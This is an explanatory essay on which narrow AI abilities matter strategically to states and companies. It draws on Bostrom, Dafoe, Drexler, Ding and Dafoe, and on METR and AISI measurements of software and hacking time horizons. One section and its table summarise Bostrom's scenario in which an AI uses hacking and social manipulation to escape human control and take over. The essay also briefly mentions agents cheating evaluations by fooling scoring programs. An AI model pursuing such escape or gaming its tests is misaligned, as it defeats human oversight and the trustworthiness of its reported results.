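# Strategically significant narrow AI capabilities: which specialised abilities matter most to states and companies

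## What a narrow AI capability is and why strategists single some out

A narrow AI capability is an AI system's ability to do one kind of task well, such as breaking into computers, spotting vehicles in satellite images or predicting the shape of a protein. Most matter mainly to the people who use them. A few could change what a state can do to its rivals, or what a company can do in its market, so much that leaders have to plan around them. Researchers have been trying to identify these few since the mid-2010s.

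Machines that did a single task mattered in war well before that. From 1941 the German High Command increasingly used a cipher machine, codenamed Tunny by the British, for its messages to army group commanders. In November 1942 William Tutte, a mathematician at the British codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, found a statistical way to recover some of the machine's settings from an intercepted message. To use it, a codebreaker had to lay two strings of dots and crosses side by side, count the places where they agreed, shift one string along by a character and count again, until the agreement rose to about 55%. Done by hand, one long message might have taken several hundred years, according to an estimate by Tutte's colleague Max Newman reported in Copeland's *Colossus*. The engineer Thomas Flowers built an electronic computer, Colossus, to do the counting, and The Record's *GCHQ celebrates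 80th anniversary of world's first digital computer* dates its arrival to January 1944. By April 1945 ten of them were running round the clock. The machine cut decoding from weeks to hours, according to the Otago Daily Times' *80th anniversary of secret code-breaking computer*, and its decrypts convinced the Allies before D-Day that Hitler had fallen for their deception about where they would land.

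Colossus followed a procedure that people had worked out in advance, whereas modern AI gets its abilities through training. An AI model is a program in which a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, determines how an input becomes an output. Training automatically adjusts those numbers over a great many trials so that the outputs get better. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company OpenAI, explains that training requires a way to specify a good output, either with examples, such as labelled photographs, or with a score, such as winning a game. It concludes from the years up to 2016 that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers of computation, will solve any problem where people can measure success, given enough computing power and data. That is a sweeping rule to draw from work on images and games, but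 it helps to explain why AI becomes very good at some things long before others. People can quickly check whether a program got into the test computer, but they have no equally quick way to score a peace treaty.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal instead of giving one answer. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The developer then has no practical way to take it back.

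### Capability, system and application

The wartime case also shows the difference between a capability, the system that supplies it and its uses. Bletchley Park's capability was reading Tunny messages fast enough to act on them. Colossus was only part of the system that supplied it. The machine usually found the settings of five of Tunny's twelve wheels, and codebreakers worked out the rest with pencil and paper. Checking whether the deception had worked was one of the capability's many uses.

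The capability also predated the machine. Copeland writes that between July and October 1942 the codebreakers read nearly every message by hand, because German operators carelessly transmitted each message's settings unencrypted. When the Germans changed their procedure, the codebreakers could read fewer messages, though they were no less skilled. Electronics later made up for much of the lost information.

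An AI capability is likewise separate from the system that has it and the purpose it serves. A rival can develop the same ability with a different system, so stealing or banning one system does not determine who has the ability. The ability to find software flaws is equally useful to engineers who repair them and intruders who exploit them.

It also helps answer an objection to studying single abilities. Pruet and colleagues argue that general-purpose advances and long-run economic strength have often shifted the balance of power more than specific weapons have. One of their examples is the marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough to let a ship find its longitude. Its makers meant it for commercial navigation, but it also brought European navies within reach of nations that had been safe from them. The chronometer had broad uses even though it did only one thing, so this history is a good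 reason to look beyond weapons but a much weaker reason to ignore narrow abilities.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

People use "narrow" in at least three senses when they describe AI, and arguments about strategy go wrong when the meaning shifts partway through.

In its oldest sense, "narrow" describes a specialised system. AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, cannot draft a letter, and a driverless car's software cannot play chess. Dafoe (2018) used the word in this sense in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford, when he wrote that a trained system could solve a particular problem well but could not generalise as broadly as a person. Systems at that time were close to or above human level at recognising faces and translating, but still failed at simple common-sense questions.

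That was a fair description of 2018. Since then, general-purpose models, above all large language models, have taken over much of the work once done by specialised systems. A single model can now hold a conversation, write software, translate and solve advanced mathematical problems. These models are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and "narrow" can also refer to a particular ability at which such a model excels. The usual example is hacking, which can emerge from a model's ability to program and reason even if nobody set out to build a hacking system. Anyone who obtains the skill in this form also gets the model's other abilities.

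Finally, a general-purpose model can be put to a narrow use, as when a foreign ministry uses one only to translate newspapers. The ministry's instructions set the limit, so an outsider who sees only the translations learns little about what else the model could do. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that a narrow task can draw on very broad knowledge. Translation has clear bounds, text in and text out, but a system might do it better if it also knew psychology, history and chemistry.

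A "narrow capability" here means the ability to do one kind of task well, whether it comes from a specialised system or a general-purpose model. The ability matters more to strategy than the type of system that supplies it. A definition limited to specialised systems would leave out hacking by language models, one of strategists' main worries. It would also be hard to apply because, as Pruet and colleagues observe, the boundary is blurring as specialised functions give way to more general systems. The type of system still matters in some ways, for instance by affecting how easily a rival can copy the ability, but these effects are best examined case by case.

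### Where the question came from

The first influential list came from a scenario about an AI seizing power. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if a machine surpassed people at nearly everything. In chapter 6 he named six tasks at which great skill would help it take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, sets out the purpose of each. Bostrom called an AI's ability at one of these tasks a "superpower" only if the AI was substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation put together.

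Two points from that discussion also apply to ordinary rivals. First, AIs could have very different skill profiles, and some narrow skills could produce others. An AI that was good enough at AI research might build itself the social skills it lacked. This is a reason to rank capabilities by what they lead to as well as by what they do directly. Second, a big gain in ability need not bring a big gain in power. The guide quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who was responding to Bostrom's argument that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. He was discussing general intelligence, but his objection applies at least as well to a single skill.

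Dafoe shifted the question from a lone AI to governments and companies. He asked readers to imagine a leading laboratory that sees a good chance of reaching superhuman ability in "strategic domains" within 6 to 24 months of a big push, but doesn't know which abilities would come first. His section on kinds of AI lists candidate areas, including cybersecurity, autonomous weapons, surveillance, profiling, lie detection, persuasion, finance, manufacturing, engineering and strategy. A second list, in his introduction, adds bargaining, the mapping of social networks, the analysis of intercepted signals and images, and AI research itself. The two lists overlap a good deal with Bostrom's six tasks, though the match is loose.

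| Bostrom's task | What the AI would use it for | Nearest entries in Dafoe's lists |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence | AI research |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals against opposition | Strategy |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering people | Persuasion, manipulation, bargaining, profiling |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping control | Cybersecurity, cyber operations |
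| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Engineering, science, autonomous weapons |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for a takeover | Finance, manufacturing |

Dafoe lists surveillance, lie detection and the reading of signals and images separately, while Bostrom's scheme includes surveillance only as something that technology research might produce. The lists probably differ because they concern different actors. Bostrom's AI starts with almost nothing and has to acquire money, hardware and force. A government already has all of these, but often doesn't know what its rivals or its own citizens are doing.

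Dafoe also explained when such a list is worth making. He counted AI that is transformative in one area as "narrow" if it arrives "unbundled" from the other transformative capabilities. If progress were sudden and general, most of these capabilities would arrive at nearly the same time, and sorting them by kind or order would be pointless. He took seriously the possibility that they would arrive separately, because AI progress had tended to be gradual, piecemeal and uneven. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason broadly across domains, might be much harder to build than AI that is superhuman at surveillance, hacking or even inventing. He added that a capability need not be new to matter, because a steady fall in the cost of something people can already do may be enough to transform an industry or the world order.

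Drexler, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute a year later, proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services rather than one powerful mind. He starts from a behaviour and asks what could supply it, whereas an analyst would normally start from a complex system and ask how it will behave. Often the answer is a combination of more specialised services, some of which only coordinate the others. Developing new services is itself a service, so on his account a sufficiently complete collection would amount to general intelligence, even if no single system in it had general intelligence. His description of the market is now dated, because the separate translation, speech and image services he pointed to compete with single models that do all three. His method is still useful for analysing capabilities, since it works whichever kind of system does the job.

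By Bostrom's definition, at most one agent can hold a particular superpower at a time. Drexler therefore reserved "superpower" for an ability far beyond that of every contemporary competitor, and called an ability that is merely enormous by present standards a "supercapability". If ten countries acquire the same supercapability in the same month, none of them has a superpower. Whether one country gains a superpower depends on timing and the other players' choices as well as on the technology.

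### Spiky AI

By February 2026, strategic analysis had come to treat AI with a few extraordinary strengths as a separate case. Pruet and colleagues ask how a gap in computing power between nations becomes a gap in national power, and they think much depends on how AI responds to added resources. At one extreme its capabilities improve gradually, while at the other they improve so abruptly that even a small lead in reaching some threshold might be decisive. Between these extremes they place "spiky AI", which has extraordinary capabilities in narrow areas, and they cite the rapid improvement of models in fields related to cybersecurity. The category may be less distinct than the name suggests, because, as they also note, leading models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together.

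A simple scenario with two nations shows why the cases differ. One nation leads in AI. The other is permanently behind and can either try to cripple the leader's AI programme or wait. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the weaker nation would lose by attacking and could bear the consequences of waiting, so it has little reason to strike. If AI quickly gives the leader a decisive advantage, waiting may leave the weaker nation worse off than a pre-emptive attack would, so it is tempted to strike.

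A gradual improvement in an AI can produce an abrupt advantage. The paper's example is planning depth, the number of successive decisions whose consequences a system can reliably work out. Some situations contain traps, in which an attractive first move turns bad only several steps later. The paper mentions the reorganisation of military logistics as a classic case. If a trap closes at the sixth step, a side that can look five steps ahead walks into it, while a side that can look seven ahead can set it.

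The paper does not apply the two-nation scenario to spiky AI, but its reasoning suggests that the answer would depend on which ability is outstanding. A country can live with a rival that is much better at designing medicines. But if the rival's one outstanding ability is finding submarines, and the country relies on its submarines to retaliate after a nuclear attack, it would have many of the same reasons to strike first as in the abrupt case, even if the rest of the rival's AI were ordinary.

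## What makes a capability strategically significant

A rival's ability to find submarines is an easy case, because the danger is so plain. Most abilities are harder to judge, and people often call a technology "strategic" only because it is advanced or useful in war. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) proposed a more demanding test. They had goods and technologies of every sort in mind, from oil to AI, and reduced the question to a product of three factors:

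**strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization**

Importance is an asset's economic or military usefulness. Freight transport scores higher than high-end fashion because it contributes more to economic growth.

An externality is a benefit or cost that falls on someone other than the party making the decision. A company that pays for basic research cannot capture all the gains, so it does less research than the country would want. Similarly, a navy has little reason to spend money on something that mostly helps the air force. This factor is high when companies and military services, left to themselves, would handle the asset badly from the nation's point of view.

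Nationalization here means the degree to which the externality is rivalrous between nations, so that one country benefits and its rivals do not. It does not refer to state ownership. Fundamental medical research scores low because discoveries soon spread abroad.

The factors are multiplied because an asset needs all three to be strategic. If they were added, a high score on one could make up for a zero on another. Ding and Dafoe give the example of the M240 machine gun, which is essential to infantry platoons but easy for most countries to build or buy. It has almost no externality, so its strategic level is close to zero. A new brewing technique that rewards long practice might keep newcomers out of the market, but brewing is too small an industry to affect national power. Publications in basic science score 1 for importance, 1 for externality and 0 for nationalization, since rivals can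 read them too. Aircraft engines score 1 on all three. These scores are simplified, as each factor can take any value from 0 to 1.

The formula measures how much an asset needs attention from the top of government, which is slightly different from how much leaders have to plan around it. Leaders certainly plan around nuclear weapons, but Ding and Dafoe concede in a footnote that even these may score low on externality, because states may already take full account of their effects. Importance and nationalization are therefore better guides to whether an ability can shift the balance between rivals. Externality indicates whether companies and military services will neglect the ability unless someone above them intervenes.

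### Three kinds of externality

Ding and Dafoe describe three "logics" by which an externality can arise. Under the cumulative logic, an early lead makes it harder for anyone else to enter. Aircraft engines, for example, are expensive to research, and engineers learn to make them well only through long practice. When Ding and Dafoe wrote, Chinese defence firms still trailed the top producers despite government support.

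The infrastructure logic applies to things that improve many activities at once, so that no single user has reason to pay for the whole benefit. Germany had an early lead over Britain in radar, but its navy told its air force nothing about the work. When British bombers raided Germany at the start of the Second World War, German radar detected them, but no fighters took off. Britain had less advanced sets but quickly built radar into a working air defence system.

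Under the dependency logic, the danger is being cut off from a supply, which matters only when substitutes are scarce. Before the First World War Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives, and a British naval blockade stopped the shipments. Germany might have lost the war much earlier if it had not developed synthetic nitrogen.

All three logics apply to AI. Ding and Dafoe consider the infrastructure logic the most important because AI could improve many industries. Policymakers, however, have paid more attention to dependency, above all to who can buy advanced chips. The logics can conflict. If the US government stops American firms from selling chip-making machines to China, it exploits China's dependence, but European and Japanese competitors may win the lost sales and use the money to extend their lead.

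### Scoring four AI abilities

The scores below are illustrative. They come from judgement, and another analyst could reasonably change any of them.

| Ability or result | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite-image analysis | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| Weather forecasting | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Protein-structure prediction | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
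| Theorem proving | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Published proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Satellite-image analysis scores high mainly because of the data it needs. The methods are widely known, and Ding and Dafoe doubt that a military could keep a large lead in image recognition for reconnaissance, since such work builds directly on open civilian research. But a system has to learn from suitable images, and *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that no quantity of mobile-phone data will train a system to recognise objects from orbit. A country with its own satellites and years of labelled images has data that its rivals cannot download. The externality resembles that of radar, because an agency that labels images for its own analysts has little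 reason to consider the benefit to the army or the coastguard.

Weather forecasting is valuable to farmers, airlines and armies, but in peacetime countries share observations and many forecasts. In June 1944, by contrast, the Allies had weather reports from the Atlantic that the Germans lacked, which helped them foresee the break in the storms that they used for D-Day. If war raises nationalization from 0.2 to 0.9, the product rises from 0.11 to 0.50 and weather forecasting overtakes satellite-image analysis, with no change in the technology. As Ding and Dafoe emphasise, an asset's strategic level depends on circumstances as well as on the asset.

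Protein-structure prediction scores low for a similar reason. Google DeepMind put AlphaFold's predictions for about 200 million proteins online for anyone to use, so a laboratory in a rival country can look up the same structures. The capability would score higher if a company or state kept better predictions secret and had the laboratories to turn them into drugs or weapons.

The strategic significance of theorem proving is the hardest to judge. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof on November 20, 2026. The next day, after several independent checks, the community around Lean, a language in which a computer checks every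 step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

The proof is among the greatest achievements in mathematics, but it hardly changes what one state can do to another. Some widely used encryption relies on prime numbers, but its security depends on how hard it is to factor very large numbers, and knowing that the hypothesis is true doesn't make factoring faster. The proof is also public. It therefore belongs with basic science publications in Ding and Dafoe's classification, with a nationalization score of zero.

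The ability to find such a proof matters more strategically than the proof itself, because the system's owner could also use it to solve the mathematical problems that protect a rival's messages, and keep the answers secret. Theorem proving therefore scores 0.3 for nationalization, while the theorem scores zero. A defence ministry would learn more by asking what else the model can do than by reading the proof.

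These products are not measurements. Three middling scores of 0.5 multiply to 0.125, so a small product need not mean a trivial ability. The difference between 0.11 and 0.12 is meaningless. The exercise is useful mainly because it makes an analyst name the factor on which a claim of importance depends.

### Offence, destruction, speed and dual use

Two abilities with the same score can have opposite effects on the risk of war. Dafoe's research agenda lists further properties that help distinguish them. He calls a technology defence-biased if, for a given goal, attacking takes relatively more resources than defending, and offence-biased if the reverse is true. He expects defence-biased technology to make a world of several powers more stable.

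Whether a technology favours attack or defence can depend on who has it. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) gives the example of the machine gun, which helped attackers when only one side had it. Once both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it contributed to the stalemate in the trenches of the First World War. It is just as hard to predict which side AI will favour. Dafoe reports that the computer scientist Yann LeCun expected narrow defensive systems to beat general AI because they are specialised, but points out that the same reasoning favours narrow offensive systems.

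A destruction-biased ability makes it relatively easy to destroy value but may leave it hard to capture any. For example, an intruder who can wipe a factory's computers may be unable to run the factory. Such an ability is of little use for conquest, though it may work well for threats or revenge.

A first-mover advantage gives actors a reason to develop and deploy a capability quickly. Dafoe distinguishes the advantage of attacking first from that of developing the capability first. An advantage in attacking first is especially dangerous during a crisis, when each side may fear waiting. An advantage in developing first encourages a race in peacetime and, in the extreme, could be decisive.

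Dual use usually means that a technology has both civilian and military uses. Dafoe is concerned that, as a result, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a rival is building something dangerous or merely profitable. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a data centre training a model to repair software looks much like one training a model to attack it.

### How long exclusive use lasts

Being first to develop a capability is worth little if a rival catches up before the leader has learned to use it. The copying lag is the time until a rival has the same capability. The adoption lag is the time an organisation needs to use a capability effectively once it has it.

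Suppose the leader obtains an ability in month 0. It begins to use the ability effectively once its own adoption lag has passed. The rival gets there after the copying lag plus its own adoption lag. The leader's period of exclusive use is the difference:

**exclusive use = copying lag + rival's adoption lag − own adoption lag**

| Case | Copying lag | Rival's adoption lag | Leader's adoption lag | Exclusive use |
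|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally slow adopters | 6 months | 24 months | 24 months | 6 months (months 24 to 30) |
| Leader adopts faster | 6 months | 36 months | 12 months | 30 months (months 12 to 42) |
| Rival adopts faster | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | None: the rival is ready 6 months earlier |

When both sides adopt a capability at the same speed, their adoption lags cancel out, and the leader's advantage lasts only as long as the copying lag. The adoption lags still delay the start of that advantage. In the first case, the leader waits two years for a six-month advantage, and by then newer capabilities may have made this one outdated.

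By the same sum, a leader in the first case would gain six months by doubling the copying lag through better secrecy, or twelve months by halving its own adoption lag.

Rivals can erode a lead sooner than this calculation suggests. A rival can retrain staff and rewrite procedures while it still has only a weaker model, so part of its adoption lag may be over before it has finished copying the capability. It may also find a defence without copying anything. The leader, however, can start a new period of exclusive use by moving on to a better capability.

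### How quickly rivals can copy

Horowitz, a political scientist, expects technologies with commercial demand to spread faster than purely military ones. In the nineteenth century, railways let armies move and concentrate quickly, but merchants wanted them too, so many countries soon built dense networks and none kept a lasting lead. Stealth aircraft have no commercial market and are expensive and very complex, so few states can imitate them. AI falls between these cases. Training an advanced model takes costly hardware, which keeps many competitors out, but the finished model is software that others can run with far less computing power. Once a developer publishes the weights, others can copy the model in about the time it takes to download it.

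The best recent measurement of the gap between open-weight models and closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer, concerns hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026) that the leading open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

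AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, from problems for technically minded beginners to problems for specialists with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, performed about as well on these tasks as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released in February. The second used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks on which testers can try out attacks. One range required 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this range as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, hence the seven-month figure. AISI treats the range result as the weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks and the ranges had no active defenders.

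The figure may also be a poor guide to the future. The open models had caught up with closed models released up to February 2026, but in April two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps and does not cover abilities other than hacking.

Estimates for AI in general are in the same range. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, puts the open-weight lag at three months. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reports estimates that Chinese open models trail the best American ones by three to seven months. These comparisons rest on models that outsiders can examine, so they understate the lead of a developer that uses a model privately before releasing it. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec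 told The Cipher Brief that China also operates unpublished models, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

### How quickly organisations can adopt

When rivals can copy a capability quickly, its strategic significance depends mostly on who can adopt it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argued that to adopt a new way of fighting, a military needs enough money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change its recruiting, training and operations. He calls this adoption capacity. Organisational change is hardest when an innovation disrupts what a military sees as its main task or lowers the standing of the people who run it.

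His main example of an inventor losing its lead is the aircraft carrier, which the Royal Navy invented in 1918. The British were the best in the world at using battleships, and at first they used carriers to launch spotter planes for them. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and treated the carrier as a mobile airfield, which transformed naval warfare. Money and access to the design were not enough for the Soviet Union, which tried for decades to master carrier operations and failed.

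Horowitz applied the same reasoning to AI. Project Maven, a US programme to analyse drone video automatically, was comparatively easy to adopt because it threatened no prestigious job. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself, was a possible competitor to human pilots. The US military did not fund its production, which Horowitz blames on bureaucratic resistance.

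Evidence from 2026 fits this pattern. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an internal platform for generative AI models, 54 days after the order to launch it. About six months later it had 1.7 million active users, more than 42% of the defence workforce, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026). But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects wider adoption in the US military to be harder, especially for physical autonomous systems such as drones.

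User numbers measure access to a tool, which is only the first step towards using it effectively. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, objects that the strategy did not explain how, leaving that to later guidance, and argues that competition depends on how broadly a military integrates a capability. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most military AI programmes stall between prototype and trusted operational use. They need clean data, clear authority and connections to old systems not designed for the purpose.

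### Wide diffusion and sudden effects

Jeffrey Ding's work suggests that strategists may be wrong to single out individual abilities. A general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine or electricity, keeps improving, finds uses almost everywhere and depends on other inventions to reach its full value. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, argue that such technologies change military power more profoundly than single weapons do, but much more slowly. Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after factories reorganised so that each machine had its own motor. Industry began using dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

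Russia's experience shows that a single breakthrough may be worth little. In 1904 its military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat, but a weak electrical industry kept it from taking full advantage of electrification. Russia took until 1930 to match Britain's 1910 electricity output per person.

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding applies the argument to whole economies. He argues that whichever country spreads a general technology most widely gains on its rivals, even if another country invented it. His cases include Japan, which led in consumer electronics while computers spread further through the American economy.

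In one of two scenarios Horowitz suggested in 2018, commercially driven AI would spread quickly and narrow the gaps between militaries. Ding and Dafoe reply that acquiring a single dynamo does not amount to electrifying an army. They disagree with Horowitz less than it seems, because his scenario depends mainly on a short copying lag and their reply concerns the adoption lag. A country could download a model within months of its release and still take a decade to use it well.

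In a roundtable on Ding's book, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) question how far its theory can guide policy. Daniel Drezner objects that it offers no way to identify a general-purpose technology in advance, and that few politicians can plan for benefits that arrive decades later. Ding answers that researchers can estimate a technology's generality from the range of patents that mention it. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI, unlike earlier technologies, could drive its own spread by replacing workers. If so, the decades electricity took to spread would be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

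The objection is strongest for abilities that work by raising productivity and much weaker for those that take effect at once, because a small organisation already does the job and only has to do it better. *Engines of Power* itself gives an example from the First World War, when British codebreakers read German ciphers and tracked German communications at sea. Ding and Dafoe quote a judgement that radio intelligence was the most important single factor in defeating the U-boats. Britain did not need to reorganise its factories to benefit. Colossus, too, went to a codebreaking centre already handling the messages.

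The case partly supports Ding, because a narrow ability has more to exploit when a general technology has spread widely. Electrical equipment had been spreading through the world's navies for decades, and by then warships could hardly function without wireless, which is why the British had so many messages to intercept.

Sudden effects also change the value of a short lead. If the leader and the rival each need one month to adopt an ability and the copying lag is six months, exclusive use still lasts six months, but it starts in month 1 instead of month 24. Six months of slightly better factory planning would barely affect the balance between two large states, but a government that read a rival's secret messages for six months could learn the rival's war plans and the names of its agents. The government would still know them after the rival had caught up.

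## How fast capabilities grow and whether they arrive together

The value of a six-month lead depends on how much an ability improves in six months. Ordinary benchmark scores measure this poorly because they can't exceed 100%, however good the models become. The best-known alternative is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a stated reliability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025, when the leading models had a 50% horizon of about an hour on software tasks.

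### How to measure a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, as they finish self-contained tasks as fast as they can. A typical task is to write a function or train a program to sort data into categories, and a separate program scores the result. METR then averages the times of the successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks, most with about four human attempts. For 29% of these tasks, METR had no usable timings, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

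An AI agent then attempts every task six times with the same instructions. Staff check the runs for cheating, such as fooling the scoring program without doing the work. The whole evaluation takes at least a week or two, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

To turn the results into a horizon, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

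**log-odds of success = β × (log₂ of the 50% horizon − log₂ of the task length)**

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, the right-hand side is zero and the model succeeds half the time. On METR's original tasks β averaged about 0.6, so each doubling of task length divided the odds by about 1.8. With that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would succeed at 65% of five-hour tasks and 35% of twenty-hour tasks.

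The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. For this model it is two hours, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Extending the curve puts the 99% horizon at about three minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Still, this rough estimate shows why a model that can often do a day's work may be useless for a job in which a single failure is a disaster.

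Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every step up is a doubling. Points close to a straight line mean exponential growth, and the slope gives the doubling time. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the method does not build in the exponential pattern. A doubling time converts to yearly growth like this:

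**growth per year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)**

If the horizon doubles every 8 months, it grows about 2.8-fold a year. Doubling every 4.7 months gives about 5.9-fold growth, and every 3.6 months about 10-fold. Over two years, the horizon grows 8-fold at the slowest of these rates and about 100-fold at the fastest.

A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person ten hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average, and an agent's chance of success varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than the 50% figure suggests.

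### Software and hacking

METR at first found that models' time horizons on its software tasks had doubled every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace in 2024. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months by November 2026. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

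Models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its researchers rated none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on such hard-to-score tasks too, but researchers cannot calculate a doubling time from a rating of "not useful".

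The rapid growth may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of figures METR published in early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The reason given is that developers can expand reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a score) very quickly only while it uses a small part of their computing budget. METR's November figure was still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

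AISI has used the same method to measure models' hacking ability. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025. AISI estimated that this length took at most roughly eight months to double.

In February 2026 AISI revised its earlier estimate, calculating that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Leaving out any single model keeps the figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The new estimate is probably faster partly because the earlier one included years of slower growth. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even this faster trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous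 AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a new trend.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, made a separate estimate with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The best models in the study succeeded half the time at tasks that would take an expert about three hours. AISI and Lyptus differ on the pace, but both found that progress had sped up.

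The research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Seven months is also the upper end of AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. One release can therefore widen a leader's advantage by as much as rivals would normally make up in half a year.

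### Other domains

The widest comparison, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), is now more than a year old. It estimated horizons from published scores on nine benchmarks. Science questions, mathematics contests and programming clustered together, with horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more that doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen, by clicking and typing, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

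These numbers are rough. Many benchmarks had no record of how long people took, so the researchers had to estimate it. For one mathematics contest, an author who had sat the exam four times judged how long a contestant should spend on each question. The self-driving figure came from a different method. But such errors could hardly explain the whole gap between doubling times of 3 and 20 months. Over two years, the faster rate multiplies a horizon by 256 and the slower one by 2.3.

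| Ability | Source | Period or date | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | METR | 2025 comparison | about 3 months | 16 times |
| Software | METR | Original estimate, from 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Software | Kinniment and colleagues | November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| Hacking | AISI | Estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Hacking | AISI | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
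| Hacking | Lyptus, in The Decoder | From 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Hacking | Lyptus, in The Decoder | From 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
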